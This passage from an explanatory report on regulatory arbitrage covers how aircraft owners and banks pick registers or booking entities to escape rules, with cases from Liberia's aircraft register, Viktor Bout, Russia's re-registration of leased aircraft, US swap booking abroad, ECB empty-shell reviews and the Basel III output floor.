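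Article 83 bis offers little protection against owners who pay to avoid inspection. It requires two governments that both want the aircraft inspected, and these owners will look for a register whose government does not.

### Choosing a register for its labour law

Both of ICAO's categories concern safety, and the ITF objects that they leave out workers. The ITF's main example is Norwegian Air Shuttle, a low-cost airline that wanted to fly long-haul routes with Asian cabin crew, which Norwegian law prevented. The ITF guide cites an index of gross wages on which Oslo stood at 119 and Bangkok at 15. The airline set up a subsidiary in Dublin, Norwegian Air International, and the Irish authorities gave it an operating licence in February 2014. As an EU airline, the subsidiary could use the "open skies" agreement between the EU and the United States if the US Department of Transportation granted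 it a permit.

American and Norwegian unions asked the department to refuse the permit, arguing that the airline was undermining workers' rights and using the agreement in a way its drafters had not intended. The department granted the permit in December 2016. It concluded that the agreement's clause on labour standards gave it no independent ground to reject an airline that otherwise qualified.

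The unions also warned of a threat to safety, but this argument is weaker. Norway and Ireland both apply the EU's aviation safety rules, so the aircraft did not face a lower technical standard. As with ships, the shared standard covered safety much more fully than pay. The case provides little evidence of the long-run effect on wages, because Norwegian gave up long-haul flying in January 2021, during the pandemic.

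### Liberia's lost register

Liberia's aircraft register was an extreme example of ICAO's second kind. A UN panel of experts came across it while investigating how the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel army in Sierra Leone, got weapons despite a UN embargo. The rebels had no access to the sea, so their supplies came by road or air. Most came through Liberia, whose president, Charles Taylor, backed them.

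The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2000) contains the panel's findings on Liberian aircraft registration. Anyone could form a Liberian company in a day, without filing the names of its officers or shareholders or meeting a minimum capital requirement. The company could then register aircraft and run them from anywhere in the world. When the panel asked for the records, officials said the civil war had destroyed them, and gave the panel a list of seven aircraft. The panel had already identified more than 15 others. Airport inspectors across Africa also reported that several aircraft sometimes carried the same Liberian registration number.

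In July 2000, an Ilyushin-18 with the Liberian marks EL-ALY asked to land at Conakry, in Guinea. Its crew was Moldovan, it had flown from Kyrgyzstan by way of Burkina Faso, and its papers listed seven tons of aircraft parts for a Guinean company. The company was not in Guinea's company register, and neither Liberia nor ICAO had any record of the aircraft. The panel thought the aircraft was probably switching between several registrations, which made it practically impossible to trace.

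Middlemen abroad handled much of the registration business. A British agent, Michael Harridine, chaired the Liberian aviation authority from an office in the United Kingdom. In November 1999 the transport minister appointed Sanjivan Ruprah, a Kenyan arms broker, as the authority's worldwide agent to clean up the register. Ruprah travelled on a Liberian diplomatic passport under another name, but when the panel asked about him in Liberia, the transport and justice ministries and the police said they had never heard of him.

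Belgium, South Africa, Spain and the United Kingdom, among others, responded by banning Liberian-registered aircraft. The bans kept these aircraft out of some valuable airports, but arms traffickers had little need for those airports. Their aircraft flew charters from Eastern Europe to African war zones, refuelling at airports such as Cairo, Nairobi and Entebbe, where the authorities rarely detained aircraft carrying weapons.

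### From one register to the next

The best-documented user of these registers was Viktor Bout, a Tajik-born air cargo operator who controlled more than 50 aircraft through a network of companies. The UN Security Council panel reported that an earlier UN inquiry had identified 37 arms flights to Angolan rebels between July 1997 and October 1998, all on Liberian-registered aircraft that Bout operated.

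The UN Security Council's *Final report of the Monitoring Mechanism on Angola Sanctions* (2000) traces the history of Bout's airline, Air Cess. Air Cess was a Liberian company that opened an office at Ostend airport, in Belgium, in December 1996. It left on 31 July 1997, around the time Belgian customs officers began watching the airport more closely. Three weeks later Bout had a company in Swaziland, and some of the aircraft moved to the Swazi register. Swaziland then appointed a new regulator, who found irregular registrations and poorly maintained aircraft. According to the Sierra Leone panel, Swaziland removed 43 aircraft from its register. They belonged to five companies, some of which Swaziland believed were the same company. Bout moved on to the Central African Republic and Equatorial Guinea. By then Harridine was advertising a full service for Equatorial Guinea's register, including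 a company name and an operating certificate with "no restrictions".

Nearly all of Bout's companies, wherever they were registered, operated from the United Arab Emirates, mainly from Sharjah airport. An Ilyushin-76 based there was registered in Liberia in 1996, then in Swaziland, then in the Central African Republic, and at times carried the marks of the government of Congo-Brazzaville. In July and August 2000 this aircraft and an Antonov flew four loads of weapons to Liberia. The cargo included attack-capable helicopters, missiles, armoured vehicles and almost a million rounds of ammunition.

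The Angola investigators concluded that striking an aircraft off a register had little effect. The owner could move an entire company to another register within hours, and the aircraft did not have to be in the new country of registration. Changing registers was therefore about as easy as it is for ships. Unlike most shipowners, Bout did not risk losing business by moving, because his customers had no reason to care where his aircraft were registered.

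A weak register helped this trade but was not essential to it. In March 1999, an aircraft registered in the Cayman Islands, a British territory, carried most of a large shipment of Ukrainian arms from Burkina Faso to Liberia. It belonged to Leonid Minin, an Israeli businessman close to Taylor, and had served as Taylor's presidential jet. A certificate of airworthiness does not cover an aircraft's cargo. Liberia's register added anonymity. In the panel's view, traffickers bought registrations for short periods, without any inspection, so that nobody could identify their aircraft.

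### What closed the register

The Sierra Leone panel published its findings in December 2000. On 12 January 2001, when UN sanctions looked likely, the Liberian government announced that it was grounding every aircraft on its register until its owner proved it was airworthy. Later that month the government dismissed its registration agents, and on 6 March it revoked all the registrations. The next day the Security Council adopted resolution 1343, which demanded that Liberia keep the aircraft grounded until it had updated the register and handed over each one's ownership details.

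The United Nations' *First report of the Secretary-General pursuant to Security Council resolution 1343 (2001)* (2001) records that the government sacked the director of civil aviation for lifting the grounding order on his own authority for two aircraft, in Rwanda and Luxembourg. It also records that a delegation of West African states saw four grounded aircraft in Monrovia and heard of seven more abroad. Those 11 were fewer than half of the aircraft the panel had found or been told about a few months earlier. Some of the rest may have moved to other registers before the order.

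A second panel, which reported on Liberia that autumn, found that illegally registered aircraft were an endemic problem, according to the United Nations' *Expert Panel on Liberia Presents Report to Security Council* (2001). Some might still be flying abroad with Liberian marks, and only the airports where they landed could stop them. The panel recommended that ICAO publish a central list of registrations that airports could check, and that governments ground all aircraft belonging to three named companies. It also suggested letting Liberia reopen its register with ICAO's help. Singapore's representative complained that a country under investigation had to comply only until the panel left.

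Liberia's ship register stayed open. It had 1,734 vessels and supplied about a quarter of the government's revenue. The panel had found that some of this money was funding breaches of the embargo, so it wanted the revenue paid into a supervised account.

Closing Liberia's aircraft register removed one source of false identities, but Bout had others. Governments had more success pursuing his money and then Bout himself. The United Nations' *Security Council Committee on Liberia Updates Assets Freeze List* includes his chief financial manager, an officer of the trading company whose bank accounts had received payment for many of the weapons sent to Liberia. Thai police arrested Bout in 2008, and a US court convicted him in 2011.

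### Russia registers aircraft a second time

Until 2022, Russian airlines made heavy use of ICAO's first kind of flag. They flew more than 500 foreign-owned aircraft, according to the legal essay *Unlawful Seizure* (Ormsbee, 2023). Most were registered in Bermuda or Ireland, which suited the leasing companies because they trusted those countries' law more than Russia's. Bermuda had an Article 83 bis agreement with Russia but kept responsibility for airworthiness itself.

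The arrangement failed within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Western sanctions cut off aircraft, parts and technical support and forced many lessors to end their leases. Bermuda and Ireland could no longer reach the aircraft or be sure who was maintaining them. In mid-March they withdrew the certificates of airworthiness, without which the aircraft could not lawfully fly abroad. On 14 March Russia enacted a law that let its airlines put the aircraft on the Russian register without the consent of the owners or the existing registries. By September 2023 Russia had registered more than 350 of them.

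The obvious objection is that Article 18 allows an aircraft only one valid registration. Ormsbee considers whether Russia could argue that it had transferred the aircraft to its own register under Article 19, which leaves transfers to national law. This argument has some support from *Air One Helicopters*, in which a US appeals court ruled that the United States could register a helicopter that was still on Spain's register. The court treated the Spanish registration as no longer valid, partly because the company whose consent Spain wanted had been dissolved. In Russia's case, the Irish and Bermudian owners still existed and wanted their aircraft back. Ormsbee also points out that in practice a state registers an aircraft only after the previous state has released it. Article 18 would offer no protection if any government could skip that step.

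ICAO's Council agreed that Russia had broken the convention. In 2022 it called on Russia "to immediately cease its infractions" and reported them to the assembly of member states. Ormsbee describes this public rebuke as unprecedented. That October, Russia lost its seat on the Council. However, ICAO has no power to ground an aircraft, and Russia left the law in force.

Other states could exclude double-registered aircraft from their airspace, and Turkey and China did. Russia at first kept the aircraft on domestic routes, where the convention's rules on certificates do not apply, but Aeroflot later flew one to Sri Lanka. The threat of exclusion had little force because Russia's size made its domestic routes valuable and most Western destinations had already closed to its airlines. In the inequality, p was high, but the part of V still at stake was small.

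The lessors had registered their aircraft outside Russia but still lost control of them. Ormsbee cites an estimate that the foreign-leased fleet was worth C$13.5 billion. In June 2025 the High Court in London held that lessors had lost their aircraft in March 2022 and that their war-risk insurers had to pay. Foreign registration gave the lessors a legal claim, but the aircraft were in Russia, where the government decided whether they flew. A company that keeps AI chips in a foreign data centre runs a similar risk.

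The dispute is still open. About 203 cases remained unsettled at the end of 2025, according to Brémont's *avions loués en Russie, Moscou vise 2028* (2026), which bases the number on figures from the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. If each case concerns one aircraft, that is up to two-fifths of the foreign-owned fleet of 2022. Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026) reports that Russia's transport ministry proposed in November 2026 to extend the special rules for these aircraft to the end of 2028.

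Re-registering the aircraft did not restore the supply of parts and maintenance. By October 2026 the fleet was deteriorating and Russia was asking Vietnam for planes, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026).

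## Banks that record business where rules are lighter

A shipowner who wants a new flag has to find a registry that will grant one, but a large banking group already owns companies in many countries and can choose which of them to use as the booking entity for each deal. The rules in that company's country largely determine how much capital the group must hold against the deal and, for some products, how it may trade.

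### How booking works

Suppose a French pension fund wants protection against falling interest rates. It calls a trader at an American bank in London, and they agree on an interest rate swap, a contract in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other a variable rate on the same notional sum. The contract names the bank's subsidiary in Frankfurt as the fund's counterparty, so the Frankfurt company records the swap on its balance sheet, even if nobody there has spoken to the fund.

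The Frankfurt company now has a position but no traders to manage it, so it enters a second swap, on mirror-image terms, with the bank's London company. Bankers call this a back-to-back trade. If rates fall and the fund's swap gains €5 million, Frankfurt owes the fund €5 million and London owes Frankfurt the same. The market risk has passed to London, but Frankfurt keeps the risk that the other side of either swap fails to pay. If the London company collapsed, Frankfurt would still owe the fund the €5 million.

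The capital a bank needs for a loan can also depend on which entity records it. In a hypothetical example, a group can record a $100 million loan at its parent, whose supervisor requires capital of 12% of risk-weighted assets, or at a foreign subsidiary, where the requirement is 8%. Both supervisors give the loan a risk weight of 100%, so the parent would need $12 million of capital and the subsidiary $8 million. The borrower and the expected loss are the same either way, but the subsidiary has a third less capital to absorb losses. If equity costs the group six percentage points more than debt, replacing $4 million of equity with debt saves $240,000 a year.

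That $240,000 is S in the relocation inequality. The cost of moving, M, is close to zero because only an accounting entry moves. The home supervisor can cancel the saving by applying its own 12% to the whole group's total loans, but only if it can see the subsidiary's books.

### Branches and subsidiaries

A bank can operate abroad through a branch or a subsidiary. A branch is part of the same legal company as the head office. It has no separate capital, its debts are the whole bank's debts, and the home supervisor sets the capital requirement. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own capital, and the host state supervises it much like a domestic bank. If a subsidiary fails, its parent can legally refuse to pay its debts and lose only what it invested, unless it has guaranteed those debts.

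This division makes sense because only the home supervisor can see whether the whole bank could cover a branch's losses. It also means that two banks on the same street can lend to the same customers under different capital rules. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) describes the result in Britain before the financial crisis. The Financial Services Authority, then the British supervisor, set a separate minimum capital requirement for each British bank and each foreign subsidiary, ranging from 8% to 23% of risk-weighted assets. It had no such power over foreign branches, which made up 173 of the 277 banks in the paper's sample. The branches' home supervisors typically required a flat 8%.

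A foreign bank could avoid British capital rules by lending through a branch. American rules on swaps, however, covered the foreign branches of US banks, so a US bank that wanted to avoid them needed a subsidiary.

### Swaps without a guarantee

Swaps booked or arranged abroad had already caused two American disasters. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998 with $1.2 trillion of swaps booked to a post office box in the Cayman Islands, according to the Reuters investigation *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015). Ten years later the insurer AIG needed a $182 billion rescue because of trades by its London office.

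Congress responded to the 2008 crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act requires dealers to report swaps, trade the most common kinds on electronic platforms open to all buyers and sellers, and pass standard contracts through a clearing house, which takes over the risk that one side defaults. It also applies to activity abroad that has a "direct and significant connection" with US commerce or an effect on it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, had to decide what that meant. The five largest US banks met the commission more than 300 times between 2010 and 2013, while it was drafting the rules.

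According to the legal scholar Greenberger (2019), the key point of the commission's July 2013 guidance was its treatment of foreign subsidiaries whose swaps a US parent had guaranteed. The rules covered these subsidiaries, but those without a guarantee escaped most of the trading rules when they dealt with non-US clients. This test looked broad because US parents then guaranteed virtually all their affiliates' swaps. However, a footnote in the guidance counted only explicit promises of support, so a bank could take a subsidiary outside the test by deleting the guarantee clause from its contracts and leaving everything else as it was.

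Goldman Sachs prepared early, asking its clients in March 2012 for permission to move their swaps between its affiliates whenever it chose. A client could agree a deal with Goldman in New York in the morning and find by the afternoon that its counterparty was in London, Singapore or Hong Kong. After the guidance came out, other banks pressed their clients to give up the guarantees. By mid-2014 the five banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts, according to a derivatives lawyer whom Levinson quotes. That November, Bank of America told clients that its London affiliate would book all swaps in euros and sterling.

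The trades soon largely disappeared from the American figures. US banks' monthly volume in the interdealer market for euro interest rate swaps fell nearly 90%, from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion by August 2014. By December 2014, certain US swaps markets had lost 95% of their volume in under two years. The banks were trading as actively as before, but their London affiliates' swaps now appeared in the data as the business of European banks.

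American rules on how to trade and clear these swaps no longer applied. But the banks still had to report the swaps to a central database, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, still supervised each group's worldwide operations.

The two sides disagreed about whether the risk had also left the United States. The banks' lobby group argued in a memo to its members that removing guarantees reduced the danger to the American financial system. Legally it did, because a London affiliate's creditors could no longer claim against the parent. Critics doubted that a bank would ever let its London affiliate fail. Prices hardly changed when clients lost the guarantee, which suggests that many expected the parent to pay anyway. Clients also had little choice. JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign the new contract or find another bank.

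Bankers said they made the change because European trading platforms were refusing to deal with US banks for fear of coming under the CFTC, and foreign clients were threatening to leave. ISDA's *Summer Reading* (2015), the derivatives industry's reply to Reuters, adds that a trade with a US client had to comply with Dodd-Frank wherever a bank booked it, and that non-US clients often preferred to deal under their own country's rules. If so, these banks, unlike a shipowner who trades with Europe, risked losing a market by staying under the stricter rule.

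American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury* reported that the commission had asked the five banks about the practice. The commission then closed part of the gap with a rule, proposed in June 2015 and adopted in May 2016, that made US banks' foreign operations set aside collateral for some swaps. The rule covered any foreign subsidiary whose accounts a US parent consolidates, with or without a guarantee. In October 2016 the commission proposed to extend this approach to other swap rules, which would have removed most of the benefit of deleting a guarantee. It had not adopted the proposal when Donald Trump took office three months later, and it eventually withdrew it.

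The rule the commission adopted in July 2020 was much narrower. A foreign subsidiary without a guarantee had to count all its dealing towards the threshold for registering as a swap dealer only if it was a "significant risk subsidiary". That category excluded subsidiaries of bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision, so it left out the large banks whose trades had prompted the debate. The commission was in effect relying on the Federal Reserve to watch the risk. A law on AI could have a similar gap if it applied to the company that legally owned a model and let the developer choose which subsidiary that was.

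### Where the swaps went

The fall in volume could reflect clients' preferences, as the industry claimed, or a search for the lightest rules. In *Unintended Consequences of the Global Derivatives Market Reform* (2021), Gandré, Mariathasan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. The G20 governments had agreed on the same five-part derivatives reform but adopted it at different speeds. The researchers scored the progress of 18 countries and the European Union each quarter, then compared the scores with Federal Reserve data on interest rate swaps held by the five banks' foreign subsidiaries.

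Citigroup had almost all its swaps in the United States at the start of 2010 and more than 60% of them abroad by the end of 2015. By then, the five banks' foreign subsidiaries held swaps with a notional value of over $45 trillion. Notional value is the sum used to calculate payments, and it far exceeds the amount at risk. A country's share of a bank's swaps was 3 to 11 percentage points lower for each additional part of the reform the country had completed, depending on the statistical model. Even the low estimate exceeds the average country's share of 2.2%, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

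The most persuasive test concerned foreign exchange swaps, which much of the reform did not cover. If the banks had simply been expanding in countries that were slow to reform, they would have moved these swaps there too, but they did not. The link was also most robust for central clearing, a part of the reform that imposes heavy costs on banks.

From 2016 the other countries caught up with the United States, which reduced the incentive to book swaps abroad, but only a little of the business returned. Gandré and colleagues conclude that the United States lost this business permanently by acting first, which matters to any state considering regulating before others. They also found that in countries that had carried out more of the reform, the banks' subsidiaries had steadier trading portfolios, as intended, but were closer to insolvency overall, perhaps because they took more risk in other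 business to make up for the reform's cost.

### Whether loans follow lighter rules

Swaps are unusually easy to move because they are standard contracts and require little local knowledge. A lender, by contrast, has to judge whether a borrower will repay, which is often easier from nearby.

Bank lending tends to flow towards countries with lighter regulation. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tracked the claims of banks from 26 countries on borrowers in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007, and matched them with surveys of bank regulation. Claims on the average country grew by 2.9% a year. Other things being equal, claims grew 2.25 percentage points faster on the country that restricted banks' activities least than on the one that restricted them most.

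Weak rules alone did not attract much money. Regulation had a much stronger effect in developed countries where property and creditors' rights were well protected. A one-standard-deviation increase in creditors' rights was associated with about six percentage points more growth in inflows, a much larger effect than that of looser restrictions. A lender gains little from light capital rules if the country's courts will not help it recover a debt. This is one reason a bank cannot choose its booking entity as freely as Viktor Bout chose aircraft registers.

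These figures show where the money went but not which supervisor's rules applied, because they classify loans by the bank's nationality. A loan from an American bank's London office to a British bank, for example, counts as a flow from the United States to Britain. Demirgüç-Kunt, Horváth and Huizinga (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Loan Location Decisions by Multinational Banks*, studied where banks book their contributions to syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Their data cover 214,230 contributions by 42 banking groups between 1999 and 2014. For each contribution, they compared the country where the group booked it with the other countries where the group had a bank. This holds the borrower, the loan and the banking group constant, so only the location varies.

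The odds that a group booked the loan in a given location were 20.7% lower where capital rules were one standard deviation stricter. For a location with an average chance of being chosen, that means a drop from about 18% to 15%. The effect was larger for groups that were short of capital and for borrowers that were easy to get information about, such as those with a credit rating. When a bank books an obscure borrower's loan far away, it gives up local knowledge, which raises C, the extra cost of operating elsewhere.

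The effect appeared in 1999–2006 but not in 2007–2014. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues attribute the change to the extra capital that banks held after the crisis. A bank that already has more capital than any of its supervisors requires saves little by booking a loan under a lower requirement. Foreign subsidiaries also accounted for only about 7% to 16% of cross-border syndicated lending by volume.

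Britain's system of separate capital requirements for each bank provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. The Financial Services Authority based its decisions mainly on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting, not on how fast it was lending, so changes in the requirements worked somewhat like an experiment. Aiyar and colleagues found that banks under British capital rules lent less when their requirements rose, while branches of foreign banks lent more. The branches offset about a third of the reduction, which seriously weakened the policy but left most of its effect in place.

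In a related paper, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek found that loans passed from a foreign group's London subsidiary to its London branch explained only part of the shift in lending to branches. Branches also won business from unrelated competitors, so forcing each foreign bank to choose between a branch and a subsidiary would not stop the shift. The researchers concluded that supervisors in different countries would have to cooperate.

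A strict home regulator may also push risk abroad. *When the cat's away the mice will play*, by Ongena, Popov and Udell, covers 155 banks and 9,613 firms in 16 countries of central and eastern Europe, where western banks owned most of the banking system. In the Czech Republic, for instance, subsidiaries of an Austrian, a Belgian and a French bank dominated lending, and each was strong in different towns. The researchers could therefore compare firms in the same country whose local banks had parents under different rules.

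Banks that faced tighter restrictions on their activities or more competition at home had lower lending standards abroad, meaning that they lent more readily to firms without audited accounts. Higher capital requirements at home had a similar but weaker effect. In their 2011 draft, Ongena and colleagues estimate that an audited firm was 6.4% less likely to have trouble getting credit where the local banks came from countries with high barriers to new competitors than where those barriers were low, but an unaudited firm was no better off. The data did not show which bank had turned down which firm, so the researchers inferred it from the branches in each town.

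Banks also respond to rules outside finance. Benincasa, Kabas and Ongena (2022) found that banks increased their cross-border lending when climate policy at home became stricter.

### A less harmful reading

A bank that leaves a strict country may be escaping a rule that prevents sound business, and it may bring good management with it. Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, summarises a study with Andrew Karolyi that compared this explanation with the race to the bottom. They examined 916 cross-border and 7,297 domestic bank takeovers between 1995 and 2012. Cross-border buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules, as the arbitrage theory predicts, but they did not necessarily pick the countries with the weakest regulation. The target's share price also rose more when the buyer came from a stricter country.

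Share prices are an imperfect guide to safety, because shareholders also gain if a bank takes risks that taxpayers will have to cover. A higher price could therefore reflect the behaviour that regulators fear. A 2013 draft of the study, *Government regulation and cross border bank acquisitions*, partly answers this objection, as it found no evidence that either the buyers' or the targets' peer banks contributed more to systemic risk around the time of the deals. Takeovers also differ from booking a swap in London, because the buyer acquires a working bank with staff, customers and a local supervisor.

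### Supervising the whole group

The standard remedy for banks recording business where rules are lighter is consolidated supervision, in which the home supervisor examines a group's worldwide business as if it were one bank. This became an international requirement because of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which the Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded in 1972. BCCI had its holding company in Luxembourg, its two main banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers in London. Luxembourg's authorities were formally responsible for supervising the group, though it did almost all its business elsewhere.

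Until 1987 one accounting firm audited BCCI's Luxembourg bank and another audited its Cayman bank, which helped managers hide losses by moving them between the two. Regulators in several countries closed BCCI in July 1991. By then it operated in about 70 countries and had concealed enormous losses through years of fraud.

The Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that writes international banking standards, had recommended consolidated supervision since the late 1970s, and in 1992 it set minimum standards. The standards require a capable home supervisor to oversee every international bank on a consolidated basis and to have the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices. Both the home and host supervisors must consent before a bank opens an office abroad. If the host finds the home supervision inadequate, it can restrict the bank or keep it out.

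National laws gave these standards force. A 1991 American law required foreign banks to get the Federal Reserve's approval before opening offices, and made consolidated supervision at home a main condition. A 1995 European directive required a bank to have its head office and registered office in the same member state; BCCI's had been in different states. A host state can thus refuse entry to a bank because its link to its home state is too weak, but the *Saiga* ruling established that states cannot disregard a ship's flag for that reason.

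Consolidated supervision should remove the saving in the invented loan example, because the parent's supervisor would apply its 12% to the subsidiary's loan as well. The results for 1999–2006 suggest it did not remove the saving completely, since groups still preferred to book loans where capital rules were looser. The quality of the home supervisor also matters. Ongena and colleagues found that strict home rules had more effect on lending standards abroad when supervision at home was less efficient. Consolidated supervision also doesn't help much with rules about individual transactions. The Federal Reserve supervised all five American swap dealers throughout, but their trades still escaped the CFTC's clearing and trading rules.

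To oversee a whole banking group, a supervisor also needs help from supervisors abroad. Supervisors sign agreements to share information or inspect banks together, but these typically cover only about a quarter of a group's operations, according to Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025), in *Supervisory arbitrage and real effects*. Groups respond by shifting activity to subsidiaries that the agreements do not cover. When an agreement tightened supervision in one country, a group's subsidiaries in other countries made larger loans at lower interest rates. The estimated increase in loan size is nearly two standard deviations for a one-standard-deviation rise in coverage, which is so large that the exact figure may be unreliable.

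The extra loans went mostly to sound firms that the bank already knew, and those firms invested more and earned higher profits. Beck and colleagues do not conclude that the arbitrage is desirable overall, because it can still weaken financial stability. But they point out that a country with looser supervision may gain cheaper credit while other countries share the risk. This may help explain why some governments are slow to cooperate, and Liberia had a comparable reason to protect its ship register.

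Supervisors can also limit how much one company in a group may owe another, which directly affects back-to-back trades. In *Cross-border banking, intragroup exposures, and risk-taking*, Cuijpers and Vlahu (2026) find that such limits constrain how multinational groups allocate capital, and conclude that regulatory tools can reduce risks within these groups.

### A buffer that follows the borrower

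Another remedy is to apply the same rule whichever entity books the loan. Basel III includes a countercyclical buffer, which is extra capital that a national authority can demand when lending in its country grows too fast. On its own, such a demand would shift some lending to banks it doesn't cover, as British capital requirements did. In a passage that Aiyar and colleagues quote, Paul Tucker, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that the effect would weaken if foreign lenders were "completely free to step into the gap".

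The Basel members therefore agreed on reciprocity. When one of them sets a buffer rate, the others must make their own banks apply it to loans in that country. Each bank's buffer is the average of the national rates, weighted by where its private-sector credit exposures are. Suppose Britain sets a rate of 2%, every other country's rate is zero, and a Dutch bank has 30% of these exposures in Britain. The bank must hold extra capital equal to 0.3 × 2% = 0.6% of its total risk-weighted assets. The requirement is the same whether it lends from a London branch, a London subsidiary or its head office in Amsterdam.

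Unlike a market-access rule, reciprocity reduces the saving from leaving, S, almost to zero. It works only if each home supervisor is willing to make its own banks hold more capital because of a boom in another country. Banks accept this more easily because their foreign competitors face the same requirement.

The agreement makes reciprocity compulsory only up to a rate of 2.5%. Above that, each state may decide whether to match a foreign rate. It covers only this buffer, so it would not have stopped the British leak, which came from requirements for individual banks. It also does not apply to non-bank lenders, such as investment funds.

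### The traders who stayed in London

When Britain left the EU's single market, banks lost the right to serve EU clients directly from London. Many set up or enlarged subsidiaries in the euro area, which brought them under the supervision of the European Central Bank (ECB). They booked trades in the EU to keep access to its clients, whereas the American swap dealers were seeking lighter rules. But the London banks had a similar reason to move as little as possible.

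The ECB worried about "empty shells", which IFR's *ECB targets 56 trading desks in “empty shells” clampdown* describes as EU entities that book the exposures while the traders, infrastructure and risk management stay in London. In a crisis, such an entity might lose contact with the only people who understood its positions, or its London affiliate might be unable to pay what it owed on the back-to-back trades, leaving the ECB responsible for a bank that nobody in the euro area could run.

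Before Brexit, the ECB told banks that it would not accept empty shells, but most of their plans fell well short of its expectations. In May 2020 it began a desk-mapping review, which examined the banks' trading desks one by one. According to the ECB's *Post-Brexit stocktake and the way forward* (2023), the review covered 264 desks at seven banks, with €91 billion of risk-weighted assets and €4 billion of net trading income. The ECB had already dealt with an eighth bank separately. The eight were the five American swap dealers plus Barclays, HSBC and UBS.

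About 70% of the 264 desks used back-to-back booking, according to FStech's *ECB demands London investment banks move staff to EU*. Another 20% were split desks, in which a bank creates a second version of its main desk inside the euro area to manage part of the risk. The ECB judged 56 desks to be material, and these accounted for about 40% of the risk-weighted assets.

The ECB wanted banks to run 14 of the 56 material desks entirely from within the EU and to strengthen the local staff and controls of the rest. Senior traders had to be present and report to the European entity, which also needed its own treasury and independent access to critical systems. The ECB expected the number of traders to rise from 174 to 306. This would raise the average from about three traders per material desk to between five and six. Banks would have up to 18 months to comply after receiving the final decisions.

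For banks of this size, 132 traders is a modest number, and 208 of the desks did not count as material. Still, the ECB could demand far more than Liberia ever asked of ship or aircraft owners, because the banks needed ECB permission to reach clients in the euro area. The ECB reported that some banks had stopped arguing about moving people from London and had begun hiring locally for business reasons.

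UK Finance, which represents banks in Britain, objects to a uniform policy against remote booking. It accepts that badly governed remote booking is dangerous, but argues that a well-managed model has benefits and that restrictions split markets in ways that can themselves threaten financial stability. A global bank can offset a French client's position against a Japanese client's if one desk manages both, and it loses some of that advantage when every supervisor requires a local desk. The British regulator took a more flexible line on remote booking than the ECB, but it had less reason to worry about empty shells because the traders already worked in London.

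## Basel III: a bank capital standard delayed and diluted by the states that agreed it

Banks can also escape a rule without moving anything if their home government delays or weakens it, as happened with the last part of Basel III. National supervisors agreed that part between 2017 and 2019 and promised to apply it from January 2023. By early December 2026 the United States had still not adopted it, and the EU and the United Kingdom had postponed some or all of their versions while they waited for the United States to act.

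### A committee without legal powers

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, created the Basel Committee in 1974, after the collapse of the German bank Herstatt caused losses abroad. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors, now from 28 jurisdictions, and it meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland.

Under the Committee's charter, its decisions have no legal force, and members only commit themselves to put the standards into national law. Unlike a flag state that ignores a maritime convention it has ratified, a government that ignores a Basel standard breaks a promise but not international law. Those who write the national rules are often not the people who made that promise. In the EU, the European Parliament and the Council of member governments write banking law, and neither sits on the Committee. In the United States,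 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency write the rules after public consultation, and their leaders may have changed since the negotiation.

The first part of Basel III, agreed in 2010, raised the amount and quality of capital that banks need. The final part mostly changes how banks calculate risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee published most of it in December 2017 and the rules on trading in January 2019. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the members jointly agreed the first delay, moving the start date back by a year to 1 January 2023.

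### The output floor

A bank can calculate its risk-weighted assets by a standard method, which fixes a risk weight for each type of loan. With its supervisor's permission, it can instead use internal models, which estimate how likely each borrower is to default and how much the bank would then lose. A good model measures risk more accurately than a fixed table, but a bank has a reason to build one that produces low estimates of risk. In 2013 the Committee had 32 large banks assess the same hypothetical borrowers. Their estimates differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark.

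The output floor limits how far a model can reduce the total:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (model result) and (floor × standard result)

Suppose a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of €50 billion and the standard method gives €100 billion. At the full floor of 72.5%, the bank must use €72.5 billion. If its capital requirement is 10%, it needs €7.25 billion of capital instead of €5 billion, or 45% more. The floor would not affect a bank whose models gave €80 billion, because that is already above €72.5 billion.

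The agreed timetable raised the floor in steps, from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in 2028. The EU started two years late, at 50% in 2025, and will reach the full floor in 2030. The UK postponed its start from 2026 to January 2027 but kept 2030 as the final date, so its floor will start at 60%. The table shows the capital, in euros, that the same bank needs in each place.

| Year | Agreed Basel timetable | EU | UK |
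|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65% floor, €6.5 billion | 55% floor, €5.5 billion | No floor yet, €5 billion |
| 2027 | 70% floor, €7 billion | 60% floor, €6 billion | 60% floor, €6 billion |
| 2030 | 72.5% floor, €7.25 billion | 72.5% floor, €7.25 billion | 72.5% floor, €7.25 billion |

In 2026 the bank needs €500 million less capital in London than in Frankfurt, and €1.5 billion less than the Basel timetable would require. The two cities' requirements become equal in 2027, but both are still €1 billion below the agreed level.

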